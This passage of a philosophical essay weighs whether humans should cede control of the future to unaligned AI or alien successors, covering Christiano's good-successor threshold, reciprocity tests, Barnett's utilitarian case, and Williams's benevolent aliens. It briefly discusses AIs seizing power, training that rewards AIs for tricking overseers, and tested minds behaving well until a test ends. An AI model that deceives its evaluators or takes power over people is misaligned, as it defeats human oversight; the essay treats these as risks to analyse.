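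Keeping the questions apart doesn't make it easy to act well on both. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, they will find it extremely hard to avoid being threatened by those systems without mistreating them.

Christiano thinks that what an AI wants matters far more for the distant future than what it feels, because its wants will shape everything else. In the discussion under his post, he considers an AI that wants certain objects to exist, where the objects happen to be conscious and enjoy their lives. He would still expect little value from this, since nobody would be trying to make those lives good.

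### The 0.9 threshold

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He judges the successor by what it would do with the rest of the universe, and sets aside what would happen to people on Earth.

If our own success is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Handing over is better only if v, the value to us of the strangers' future, is above 0.9. This standard is demanding, since even a future that Ruth considered four fifths as good as human success would fail it.

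The threshold depends on the risk of extinction. It would be 0.99 at a 1% risk and 0.5 at a 50% risk. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with language models, criticizes Christiano for giving little support for choosing 10%. But he uses the figure to define a good successor rather than to forecast, and someone facing a real decision could use her own estimate.

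The score of 0 for extinction is less certain. One commenter points out that worthwhile alien life might eventually use the same stars if humans died out. If that prospect is worth 0.5, the value of the gamble rises to 0.95, and the strangers would have to be better to match it. Another commenter cares mostly about suffering and fears that an indifferent AI might create vast numbers of suffering minds as tools. The AI's future could then score below 0, which would make extinction the better outcome.

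Christiano very tentatively guesses that the value of unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about 25% of what people would lose by building them. If that means a typical unaligned AI has a v of 0.25, handing over to one would make sense only if the risk of extinction was above 75%. He adds that further thought could move his 25% estimate to 0% or above 90%.

### A civilisation in a computer

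Christiano then describes a method, which he calls implausible and "completely insane", of building an AI. People simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until an intelligent civilisation evolves. When it is slightly less advanced than ours, people show it the real world and give it control.

The simulated aliens know less than we do at that point, but they might run a thousand times faster and would soon overtake us. Ecological disasters wouldn't threaten them as they threaten us. They would also find it easier to manage any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

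If every civilisation did this, each would give up its home and get another from strangers who had simulated a civilisation like it, and none would have to take the 10% risk. Christiano calls the result an interstellar shuffle.

Suppose there are only two civilisations, and each values the other's future at v. If both gamble, the two regions together are worth 0.9 + 0.9v to us. If they swap, the region where people like us are now in charge is worth 1 to us, and the one we gave up is worth v. The swap is better even if v is 0. So if the other side is certain to reciprocate, and does so only because we would, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.

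This sum counts a humanity that wakes up in an alien computer as worth as much as our own. Some people would rather go on living in their own universe and might regard the shuffle itself as a catastrophe. Christiano doubts this, and also that small details of a civilisation's origin affect its value much. He asks whether life would be worth less if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones.

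### Why handing over here could matter elsewhere

The two civilisations may never meet, so it is unclear how our generosity could affect theirs. Christiano thinks updateless decision theory supports the swap. On this theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares this to a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing which position in society they will hold. Someone who didn't know which civilisation she would belong to would prefer that all civilisations swap, because each would then get 1 by its own values instead of 0.9.

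Christiano thinks the argument should also persuade a causal decision theorist, who counts only what an action will cause. We might be the simulated civilisation, and strangers might be watching to see whether we would hand over control. Let s be the probability that we are inside such a test. If we are, handing over gets us the strangers' world, worth 1, and refusing gets us nothing. If we are not, handing over gets us v and refusing gets us 0.9. Handing over is then better if

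s + (1 − s)v > 0.9(1 − s)

s has to be above about 0.29 if v is 0.5, and above about 0.47 if v is 0. These are high probabilities for most people. Christiano also says the argument depends on how well the testers can judge our intentions, and on whether we could look nice and then cheat.

He also finds the golden rule compelling apart from decision theory, even where nobody can repay him. He says he wants to help animals in factory farms largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He would likewise hesitate to see the people of Earth wrong the people of Alpha Centauri. If an AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do, he would find the golden rule argument extremely compelling. But he thinks there are almost certainly differences, and an automated PepsiCo was never in a position like ours.

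### Giving to anyone and giving selectively

Some civilisations will not hand over control. Christiano calls those that would "nice" and the rest "mean". A mean civilisation keeps its own region and may receive another.

Imagine ten civilisations, five nice and five mean, each of which values only its own success. The five nice ones can gamble as the mean ones do, give their regions to civilisations picked at random from the ten, or give them only to nice civilisations. Each civilisation can then expect the following by its own values:

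| What the nice civilisations do | Each nice one gets | Each mean one gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Give to anyone | 0.5 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Give only to the nice | 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

Someone behind the veil who thought she was equally likely to be any of the ten would prefer either kind of giving to the gamble. She would have no reason to choose between the two kinds, since their totals are the same, but their incentives differ. If the nice give to anyone, a civilisation does much better by being mean, and any that can choose will probably stop giving, whereas if the nice give only to the nice, a civilisation loses 0.1 by being mean.

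Christiano therefore proposes that people test the simulated aliens first, and give them control only if they would have done the same in our place. If one civilisation in ten passes, people will have to run about ten simulations to find one that does. They would also be responsible for what happened in those simulations. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* raises the worry that the simulated beings could suffer. Ruth would object further, because evolution would presumably have to produce a great many suffering animals before it produced anyone to test.

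One commenter adds that it is not enough for the aliens we choose to be nice. They may later face the same decision, and if they would give control to anyone, giving it to them amounts to giving it to a random civilisation. So they must also be selective, and must choose others who are selective. The commenter models civilisations as points in a network, where each has some probability of passing control to each of the others, and some probability of keeping it and then either dying out or succeeding. The commenter suggests that a sensible policy, though probably not the best possible one, might be to look for an easily recognised group whose members have some chance of succeeding alone and mostly pass control to one another when they can't.

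### Predicting strangers

In reply, Christiano suggests a simpler rule of letting the aliens out with a probability equal to your estimate of the chance that they would follow this same rule. The commenter objects that the rule refers to itself, so somebody would have to work out exactly what it means. Christiano thinks an observer could recognise the behaviour without a formal definition, much as one can see that somebody is building an AI.

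They disagree more seriously about whether anyone could make the prediction. The commenter says people understand very little about how alien minds and societies would develop. Predicting that development might be about as hard as aligning an AI, and people who could do it might be able to use the same knowledge to build an aligned AI from simulated evolution.

Another problem is that, to watch the aliens make their decision, we would have to simulate them while they simulated others. A perfect simulation of them, including all their computers, would have to run on our computers, so we could hand control only to civilisations that used less computing power than we do. Otherwise we would have to guess how they would behave in a situation we couldn't reproduce.

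Christiano answers that people able to rerun evolution could test the aliens in many smaller situations, and could recruit some of them to explain the rest. They could also show the aliens faked results of enormous computations, since simulating a person who believes she has seen such a result takes little more computation than simulating the person. He thinks someone might use these methods to predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

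This is a fair reply about cost, but it doesn't address the risk of deception. Aliens who suspected a test would have a strong reason to behave well until it was over, and the causal argument for being nice depends on the aliens having that suspicion. If that argument is good, nice behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of what the aliens would do with real power.

Imperfect tests matter because the benefit of handing over depends on how closely other civilisations' choices follow ours. Let q be the amount by which our being willing to hand over raises the chance that strangers give a region to people like us. We then get v here and, with probability q, a region worth 1 that would otherwise have been worth 0.9v to us, since the strangers would have gambled with it. Handing over is better if

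v + q(1 − 0.9v) > 0.9

| Worth of the strangers' future (v) | Handing over is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

Strangers contribute nothing to q if they would give us a region regardless of what we did, or if they would never give us one. Unless Ruth already likes the strangers' future a good deal, she needs to be confident that they can tell what her civilisation would do and will act on it. Christiano's thought experiment shows that she would need to know this, but it gives her no reason to be confident that it is true of real aliens.

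### Wei Dai's division

In the discussion, Wei Dai divides good successors into two kinds. Directly good successors use our part of the universe in ways that are good by our values. Indirectly good ones may do nothing we care about, but handing control to them "causes" others to give control of some remote region to an AI aligned with our values. He puts the word in quotation marks because no signal has to pass between the two places.

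Calculations with v and q separate directly good successors from indirectly good ones. A successor with a v of 0.95 is directly good, and Ruth should prefer it to the gamble even if nobody reciprocates. One with a v of 0.1 can be good only indirectly. Another commenter argues that a successor worth welcoming must have values like ours and is therefore aligned. This is plausible for directly good successors, though the disagreement is partly verbal because Christiano defines alignment narrowly. The argument doesn't apply to indirectly good successors, since reciprocity could justify giving a region to strangers even if we find their use of it worthless.

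Christiano is weakly inclined to care more about the indirectly good kind, though he thinks the distinction may be partly a matter of words. If Ruth chooses from far enough behind the veil, she doesn't yet know her own values, so it is hard to say whether she values the strangers' success or is trading with them.

Dai also asks whether the golden rule belongs among an agent's values or among its reasons for choosing a policy. Someone who includes it in both may count one intuition twice. Suppose Ruth scores the strangers' future at 0.3, but adds another 0.3 because she feels she should treat them as she would want them to treat her. With q at 0.7, handing over would be worth about 0.81 without the addition and 0.92 with it, so only the addition brings it above 0.9. But if her feeling was just a rough sense that decent civilisations do well by helping each other, q already reflected it.

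Christiano replies that the intuition comes before any separation between values and decision theory. If he learned that decision theory fully explained it, he would treat it as weaker evidence that he values the aliens for their own sake. He might still accept some double counting, which seems reasonable if Ruth has two separate reasons, such as concern for what the aliens will feel and an interest in mutual aid. She would have to check that she could hold either one without the other.

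### Whether unaligned minds would do worse than humans

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, reaches a more welcoming view without using reciprocity. He considers total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future is the one with the most total well-being. A utilitarian gives human preferences no special weight, and an AI civilisation will presumably satisfy its own preferences. Barnett therefore argues that, on a utilitarian view, aligning AI systems with human preferences may be roughly neutral.

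The argument would fail if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Satisfaction can also have value even when the goal is pointless, and an AI might enjoy making paperclips as much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

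It would also fail if humans were more likely to fill the universe with happy beings on purpose. Barnett replies that few humans are utilitarians, and that people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence for other reasons, such as to eat them. AIs that learned from human writing would share many human moral concepts, and some might be more utilitarian than we are. He still thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive now, whose interests he takes seriously.

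One critic replies to Barnett that even a small altruistic minority might account for most of the value, because beings who deliberately use computers to create good lives could produce vastly more well-being than an economy produces as a side effect. Barnett answers that happiness sought for selfish reasons counts just as much. The critic still disagrees, because about ten billion selfish humans are very few compared with the minds an altruist could create. The same is true of selfish AIs, so the disagreement is about whether humans or AIs would include more altruists of the right kind.

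Another critic grants Barnett's claim that AIs would share our broad moral concepts, and offers a simple model in which a million sets of values fit those concepts. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, including yours, so an aligned AI would give yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI would draw its values at random from the whole million, so yours would get an average weight of 1/1,000,000. Human control is therefore a thousand times better by your values in this model.

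In this model, sharing our concepts doesn't make an AI any more likely to share our values. Barnett, however, expects AIs to form preferences similar to those in the human data they learn from. If there is a 50% chance that an unaligned AI draws its values from the same thousand as humans, your values get an average weight of about 1/2,000, and human control is only about twice as good for them as AI control. Barnett also asks whether the critic should fear the next human generation just as much, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The critic says that he would worry if later generations gloried in war and slavery, but that he shares far more background with them than with an AI.

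In a separate exchange, one writer estimated that aliens would achieve 50–90% of the value of human control, and AIs that had seized power only 10–30%. He gave aliens the higher figure partly because they are in a position like ours, so he would be content to swap places with them. His opponent found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs trained on human writing. The writer replied that training might reward AIs for tricking their overseers, and that a successful takeover would be evidence that training had gone wrong. His estimate for AIs is far below 90%, and an AI that had seized power would be unlikely to reciprocate.

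### If the strangers would not reciprocate

When q is 0, the threshold returns to 0.9. Ruth may still have moral reasons to treat such strangers well. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines waking up in an alien civilisation, strong enough to kill everyone and get away with it. A nice person wouldn't kill them, even though the aliens want different things. He thinks a key feature of niceness is that it responds directly to what others prefer, so it doesn't depend on the aliens being able to return it.

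This kind of niceness is a reason to leave the aliens alone, help them when they suffer, and give their wishes some weight in decisions that affect them. It could also raise v, because Ruth may be glad that they get what they want even when she wouldn't want it herself. But v would have to exceed 0.9 before she should prefer their rule to a gamble that humans would probably win. Ruth has spent years trying to help hens, who will never do anything for her in return, but she has never thought that caring about them was a reason to give them control of her savings.

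## Whether the argument proves too much when values conflict

Suppose an envoy asks Ruth to welcome the occupation of her country because her values may be wrong, as she admits, and his people's values are different. If those two facts were enough to justify yielding to a successor, they would also justify yielding to the envoy. Since anyone's values may be wrong, the same reasoning would justify anyone in yielding to any conqueror who disagreed with them.

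The reasons for Ruth to yield to the envoy would also justify him in yielding to her, since he too may be mistaken and her values differ from his. If both followed the argument, each would surrender to the other. And if a second army approached with a third set of values, Ruth would have to surrender to both armies.

This objection shows that the argument has a fault, but not where the fault is. Someone who wants to welcome successors and turn away conquerors needs a premise that is true of the successors but not of the conquerors. Step 2 of the four-step argument, that successors will know more or will have reflected for longer, might be that premise. But the envoy says the same of his own people, so it matters how good a judge he is and how Ruth could tell.

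### What an opponent's opinion is worth

Ruth gives a credence of 0.6 to view A, that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's, and 0.4 to view B, that it matters far less. If the envoy holds B but is no better than a coin flip at picking the right view, his disagreement is no evidence for B. Her credence in B stays at 0.4, however large his army is.

The envoy could answer that victory is evidence of sound values, because countries with sound values grow strong. Suppose Ruth thinks that a country that believes B would have a 50% chance of winning the war if B were right and a 40% chance if B were wrong. The victory should then raise her credence in B from 0.4 to about 0.45, and she should still give her savings to the animals. These numbers already favor the envoy, since it is hard to see how being right about hens would help an army.

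A clever envoy may also be useless as a source. If his job is to defend B, he will say B whichever view is right, so hearing him say it again leaves her credence at 0.4. He has no single reliability, because he is certain to be right if B is correct and wrong if A is.

But perhaps he is honest, has thought hard about animals, and has a reliability of 0.8. Ruth's credence in B should then rise to about 0.73, as it would for an equally reliable successor, and she should give her money to malaria prevention. This isn't the absurd result that the objection needs, because she would only be changing her mind about a charity, not giving him the country he asked for. If an enemy is a good judge of how much hens matter, she can learn that from him, just as she could learn geometry.

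### When both sides defer

Suppose the envoy is as modest as Ruth. He has a credence of 0.6 in B and thinks her reliability is 0.8. When he hears that she favours A, his credence in A rises to 0.73. Ruth reasons the same way about him, and her credence in B rises to 0.73, so they have exchanged values. If each then treated the other's new opinion as fresh evidence, both would return to their original credences.

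Ruth and the envoy both knew that she had judged in favour of A and he had judged in favour of B, yet they drew opposite conclusions, so something has gone wrong. If Ruth started from even odds and her own thinking took her to 0.6, she was treating her own judgement as 60% reliable and the envoy's as 80% reliable. He was doing the reverse, and they can't both be right about which of them is the better judge.

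To avoid this, each has to count their own judgement as evidence on the same terms as the other's. Let r be Ruth's reliability and e the envoy's. If they start from even odds and make their mistakes independently, the odds of B to A once they have both judged are

e / (1 − e) × (1 − r) / r

Anyone who accepts the same values of r and e will get the same answer, whichever side they are on.

| Ruth's reliability | Envoy's reliability | Credence in B after both judgements |
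|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

When two equally reliable judges disagree, their judgments cancel out, however reliable they are. If Ruth and the envoy are both 80% reliable, each should become much less confident, but neither has a reason to adopt the other's view. If one is more reliable than the other, only the less reliable one should change sides.

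Ruth still has to estimate e, using evidence that doesn't assume an answer to the question about hens. If she decides the envoy is a poor judge because he accepts B, she can never learn from an opponent, but if she trusts his claim that his people are wiser, she will have to trust any conqueror who says the same. She could find out whether he has predicted the effects of past policies well, whether he has ever dropped a belief that suited him, and whether he can explain her reasons for accepting A. The long philosophical tradition he mentioned is weak evidence if its members copied one another.

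### Which versions survive

An argument based only on possible error and different values gives Ruth no reason to welcome the values of any successor, including her grandchildren and herself at sixty-five. The mere fact that her successors will hold power gives her no reason either, so she would need a different one to welcome their values.

The version of the argument that appeals to better judgement still gives a reason to change one's beliefs. It applies to conquerors as well as to successors, but only if they really are better judges, and in that case a sensible person could follow it.

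The second route, on which successors are our continuation, has a more serious problem. The envoy may be right that Ruth's grandchildren will also be his people's grandchildren, but the same would be true of immigrants who arrived with visas, whom Ruth might be delighted to have as in-laws. Since the family tree could look the same in both cases, descent can't explain why she should accept the immigrants and oppose the occupation. She could say that her continuation must carry on things she cares about, but then the envoy would need evidence other than intermarriage that his people will do so.

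A rule of reciprocity doesn't help him either, unless his government would have handed over its own country if it had been in her place. Ruth could also protect herself by trusting nobody whose values differ from hers, but that leads back to the regress where she can't trust her own later self.

These replies all depend on doubts about the envoy. A harder test is to set those doubts aside and assume that the other side is wiser and kinder.

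### Williams's aliens

Bernard Williams constructs such a case in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. Benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking aliens arrive. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans have, and have found that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable. So they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

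He expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. Some collaborators would join the aliens because they couldn't beat them, which he calls "sensible if not very heroic". He is interested only in those who would join on principle, and it seems to him that utilitarians would be among them.

The collaborators will probably appeal to principles that any rational being could accept, and Williams grants them this. Shared principles might not tell two species how to live together. If humans and aliens were too different, the best they could do might be to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But if they are to live together, nothing guarantees that the shared principles will protect human peculiarities, even as a matter of toleration. The aliens know from long experience that tolerating our kinds of prejudice causes injustice. Williams concludes that, on these assumptions,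 the collaborators must be right.

He then supposes that the aliens know enough of our history to see that our prejudices can't be reformed, and that things won't improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He doesn't say that wise aliens would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree with them. But if the collaborators were reluctant, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

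His own answer depends on an argument from earlier in the essay. He rejects both the idea that humans matter from the point of view of the universe and the idea that they are insignificant from it, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. When people give special consideration to human beings, they need only mean that human beings matter more to them. Someone who hears that there are people in a burning building needs no other reason to send help, and doesn't first ask how intelligent the people are.

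In his view, loyalty to one's species is therefore an ethical idea that people already have. They seldom need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. The only question about hens is how we should treat them, but a person who thought the same about the aliens would badly underestimate the problem.

None of this gives Ruth an excuse for factory farms. Williams regards concern for animals as part of a humane outlook, and says that opponents of the human prejudice often have a point about particular policies. He objects to the idea that people must justify caring about animals or each other by some non-human standard.

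### The comparison with racism

Racists also say that their own group matters more to them, but Williams thinks racism and favoring humans work differently. Few racists have offered "he's black" as a reason by itself. They either discriminated without feeling any need to explain or, when challenged, made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being", by contrast, seems to work as a reason without further support. Williams admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice, since a critic could take this difference as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

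In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes and answers two critics of the essay, Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu replies to the point about racism that the difference is an accident of history. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could have offered bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. He also calls species membership arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on which creatures can interbreed. He suggests that we would probably not care very much if we discovered that half of the people we know were made of silicon.

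Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, take up the burning building. They think people would make far less effort if they heard that the humans inside were permanently unconscious. In their view, what matters is that the people inside are persons, meaning roughly beings with capacities such as self-awareness and reason. They support this with two cases in which a rescuer can save only one victim:

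- If the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person, they think the rescuer must save the alien.
- If both the human and the alien are persons, they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

They suggest that a shared history could justify the preference in the second case, because humans developed their capacities for personhood only with other humans. But they think this reason is weak and applies only after one has met the stronger duties owed to all persons. They add that if even this weak preference can't withstand scrutiny, it may be on a par with racism after all.

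Grau answers that Savulescu has mistaken a claim about how people do think for a claim about how they must think. An attitude can be central to human life even if other creatures might have lacked it. He responds to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the relevant idea of a human being is an everyday one, older than any knowledge of chromosomes. He thinks we would still count our silicon neighbours as human, so the example shows only that biologists' definitions don't have much moral weight.

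This is a good answer about silicon neighbours, but it doesn't remove the comparison with racism, because everyday ideas of race were also older than genetics and came with strong feelings. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical teaching notes, raises the question of which group loyalties are acceptable and why. The notes add that a person can deny that humans are more important without adopting the universe's point of view. She may judge, as a human being, that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Ruth's concern for hens seems to be of this kind.

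In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), Cora Diamond, another defender of Williams, had already rejected the comparison between racism and favouring humans. She thought it involved fundamental confusions about how people are morally related to each other and to animals. Crary, in *Animals*, quotes her view that the difference between humans and animals "is a central concept for human life". In her view, we could not discover this difference by studying dolphins or Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned some sign language. Grau reports one of her examples, that people don't eat their dead. A corpse is not conscious or rational, so the custom is hard to explain by the capacities that make someone a person. Grau also quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who accepts that such practices are hard to justify by those capacities, but asks whether this counts against the theory or against the practices.

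Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay. She connects it with his wider criticism of moral theory. On this reading, Williams denies that people need a moral theory to justify an attachment before they may act on it. That is plausible for the custom of burying the dead, which harms nobody, but much less plausible for attachments that lead people to exclude or injure others.

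Williams himself observes that critical people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He leaves the reason open. One likely explanation is that a dominant group uses loyalty to impose its will, while a subordinate group uses it to resist another's. If so, loyalty to humanity looks bad when humans are slaughtering animals and respectable when they are living under alien rule, even if the feeling is the same in both cases.

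### Whether any impartial standard could favour the aliens

The dispute is also about whether humans could have a standard by which to judge themselves against the aliens. Utilitarians often appeal to an imaginary observer who knows everyone's experiences and cares about them all equally. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet.

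Singer and Savulescu both reply that he has described an observer who counts only suffering. An observer who also counted happiness would want to destroy the planet only if life contained more misery than happiness, and Singer says one would have to be an extreme pessimist to expect this. Grau defends the essay by comparing it to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would make everyone happy if doing so required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says he wouldn't. A sane person who felt all the world's pain might likewise find that no amount of pleasure made up for it.

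Grau's reply shows that nobody could bear to be this observer, but the observer's ranking of outcomes could still be right. The observer is a way of calculating a total, and people often act on totals that nobody could experience. Ruth, for example, can act on the number of animals slaughtered each year without feeling each death.

Singer is willing to accept what this standard might imply. In the passage Grau quotes, he thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were really so, he would reject the instinct to stand by his species and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

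Under Singer's condition, the aliens must be right that removal is better, and there must be no alternative to it. The envoy can't use this reply, because his people could try publishing their arguments first. Singer's answer also assumes that it is right to remove us if the world would be better without us. Some people who accept the aliens' judgement about what is better would reject that assumption.

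### Better values and a right to impose them

Williams's closing question combines at least three others: whether the aliens' values are better, whether the aliens may impose them on us, and whether we may resist. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Ruth might know a neighbour who is wiser than she is about bringing up children. She could admit this, ask for advice and take most of it, but that wouldn't give the neighbour the right to take her children away, even if they would turn out a little kinder. Similarly, the envoy didn't acquire a right to Ruth's bank account by raising her credence in B to 0.73. If he has persuaded her, she can send the money to malaria prevention herself. If she can't follow his reasons but has excellent evidence that he is reliable, she can choose to defer to him, and can stop if the evidence changes.

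The four-step argument concerns what an agent should believe and prefer, not what others are entitled to do to that agent. Even if the envoy wins the argument about animals, his claim to the country needs a further premise, that whoever has better values may put them into effect without the consent of the people affected.

Utilitarians may object that this distinction has no deep importance, because for them the aliens may impose their values if doing so has the best results. But better values don't guarantee better results when imposed by force. Occupations kill people, and most conquerors who thought themselves wiser were presumably wrong. Suppose that rule by a truly wiser conqueror would make the world better by 10 and rule by a mistaken one would make it worse by 30. Letting every self-confident conqueror proceed would then do more good than harm only if more than three quarters of them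 were truly wiser. So a utilitarian has a strong practical reason to keep the distinction, except in a thought experiment that removes all risk of error.

On many moral views, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to make the world somewhat better, whoever does the killing. Grau, drawing on Williams, asks whether someone who believes in universal moral principles can justify resistance without relying on loyalty to humans. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify it, but Grau objects that the question was whether morality could. But a universal principle against killing persons would protect humans because they are persons, whatever their species.

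Williams worried that any such principle might be self-serving. Ruth can test for this by reversing the roles. If humans found a planet of violent, quarrelsome people and could painlessly replace them with better ones, the principle would forbid it. A principle that restricts us too is not merely an excuse for protecting ourselves. Williams's argument therefore works best against people who judge actions only by how good the resulting world is.

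The aliens could respond that they count for more than we do. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, discusses a similar worry about enhanced humans. Several authors have speculated that technology could produce beings with a higher moral status than persons, and that it might then be permissible to harm ordinary people in some ways that are now impermissible. In a passage Grau quotes, Savulescu treats moral status as a matter of degree and says we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

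However, having higher status is different from having better values, and it would need its own argument. Being wise doesn't give Ruth's neighbour a stronger claim to a seat in a lifeboat. Anyone who thinks aliens far above us would have a stronger claim has to explain where between the neighbour and the aliens it begins.

Perhaps truly wise aliens would not want to impose anything on us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a blog post on animal experiments, imagines a vastly superior species deciding whether to experiment on humans. It argues that if the visitors have any morals, they will recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone, since even human science-fiction writers have thought of such a rule. This is a reasonable hope, but humans have also built empires, and a superior species might do the same. Still, a wiser civilisation may surpass us partly in its respect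 for other people's control of their own lives. If so, aliens who took over Earth by force would give us some reason to doubt that their values were better.

### When people may impose their values

People may sometimes impose better values on others. Abolitionists did not need slave owners' consent to free slaves. Ruth herself would support a law against the worst chicken farms, and farmers who accept B would have to obey it.

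In these cases, the people who lose control have been using it to harm others. The need to protect the victims justifies taking that control away, but only as far as their protection requires. An army that came to free slaves would have no right to replace the slave owners' music or adopt their children. If Williams's aliens objected only to how we treat hens, they might have a good case for closing the farms but not for removing humanity, as long as closing the farms was enough to protect the hens.

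But better values still matter here, because whoever intervenes has to be right that there are victims. An envoy who thinks that hens hardly matter can't claim to be rescuing them. A conqueror may also invent victims or exaggerate their suffering as an excuse. So the case for intervening requires good evidence of serious harm, and is stronger when the victims can speak for themselves or when the intervention is easy to reverse.

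The aliens' milder plan, to manage us and painlessly remove our peculiarities, is harder to judge. According to Grau, Savulescu does not seem to find it morally troubling, and treats it as removing only our prejudice in favour of our own species. But the aliens in the essay would remove whatever made people too independent, which might include much of their culture. If they altered Ruth's mind so that she no longer wanted to argue about animals, she could think they had wronged her even if every opinion they gave her was correct, just as she could with the friend who drugged her food.

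### When those displaced may resist

Whether people may resist having values imposed on them depends partly on whether the other side has a right to impose them. If the aliens have no right to remove humanity, humans may presumably defend themselves. If the aliens have come only to close the chicken farms, with good reason, a farmer has no right to shoot at them to keep his business. He might still be justified in defending his life if they tried to kill him after he had given up the farm.

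The two questions can have different answers, though. Ruth might be sure that the envoy's government has no right to invade, and still think it wrong to fight, because her country can't win and thousands would die. In other cases, both sides could be justified. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that the tiger who attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down.

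Williams thinks that aliens who proposed to eat us would be an easy case of the same sort, and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. A debate might still be useful before the fighting starts. The aliens might give up their plan if they could see what was wrong with eating people, and if we could not explain it, we might question whether we should eat animals.

Savulescu appeals instead to self-interest. He compares the situation to that of a soldier who has a duty to die for his country but may have most reason to desert. Similarly, Ruth could admit that morality requires her to make way for the aliens and still flee. This is a believable description of what people would do, but it gives her no complaint against the aliens. She could ask others to help her and expect the aliens to feel ashamed if she were resisting a violation of her rights, but not if she were only looking after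 herself.

She could even resist the aliens while agreeing with them about hens. Suppose they have convinced her that A is right after all, and that humans have done more harm to animals than any other species has. She might help them close every chicken farm in the country, and then join the resistance when they announced that they would get rid of all humans too.

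## Sharing the future and keeping revision possible

If the aliens closed the chicken farms and then left humanity alone, Ruth wouldn't have to choose between their side and hers. She could let her successors decide for a while but keep the power to stop them, or each side could decide for part of the future. Both are alternatives to step 4 of the case for welcoming change, which is that she should welcome the replacement of her values by her successors'.

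### Keeping the power to change back

Suppose a foundation run by people with different values offers to manage Ruth's savings. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they are excellent judges, whose use of the money would score 10, and a 40% chance that they are fools, whose use of it would score 0. Keeping the money and giving it to them permanently both have an expected score of 6, so she has no reason to prefer either.

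Now suppose Ruth can lend them the money for a year, see how they do, and take it back if they are fools. This arrangement scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. The extra 2.4 is its option value, what an agent gains from being able to choose later, when it knows more. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, except that Ruth learns by letting the other side act.

The gain depends on three conditions. First, she must be able to get the money back in practice. If the chance of that is k, the loan is worth 6 + 2.4k. If the foundation can afford much better lawyers, k is close to zero and the loan is no better than a gift. Second, waiting must not do too much harm. If the trial year would reduce the good she could do by more than about 29%, she should decide today. Third, she must learn something from the trial that could change her decision. If she would take the money back whatever the foundation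 did, her right to do so adds nothing.

A society can also stop learning, which makes keeping control less cautious than it looks. People who hold on to power to keep their options open can use it to lock in their own values, fixing them so firmly that later agents cannot revise them.

One safeguard is to make arrangements expire. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions should end after some period unless people reauthorise them. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join because they knew these were temporary. Negotiations for definitive agreements started after five years, and these came into force four years later. Ruth could likewise lend the foundation her savings for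 five years at a time, though this would protect her only if the foundation kept to the terms.

### Dividing the future

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes moral trade, in which people with different values make an exchange that each thinks will improve the world. For example, if Annie cares strongly about recycling and Bob cares strongly about preventing litter, Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On the largest scale, people with common-sense values might arrange the Milky Way as they liked, while total utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies.

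Suppose Ruth's community wants to live well on a modest number of planets, and can reach 95% of its best outcome with 1% of all resources. Its rivals want as many happy minds as possible, so their success is proportional to their share of resources. The two sides could toss a fair coin for all the resources or agree to divide them.

| Arrangement | Ruth's community gets | Its rivals get |
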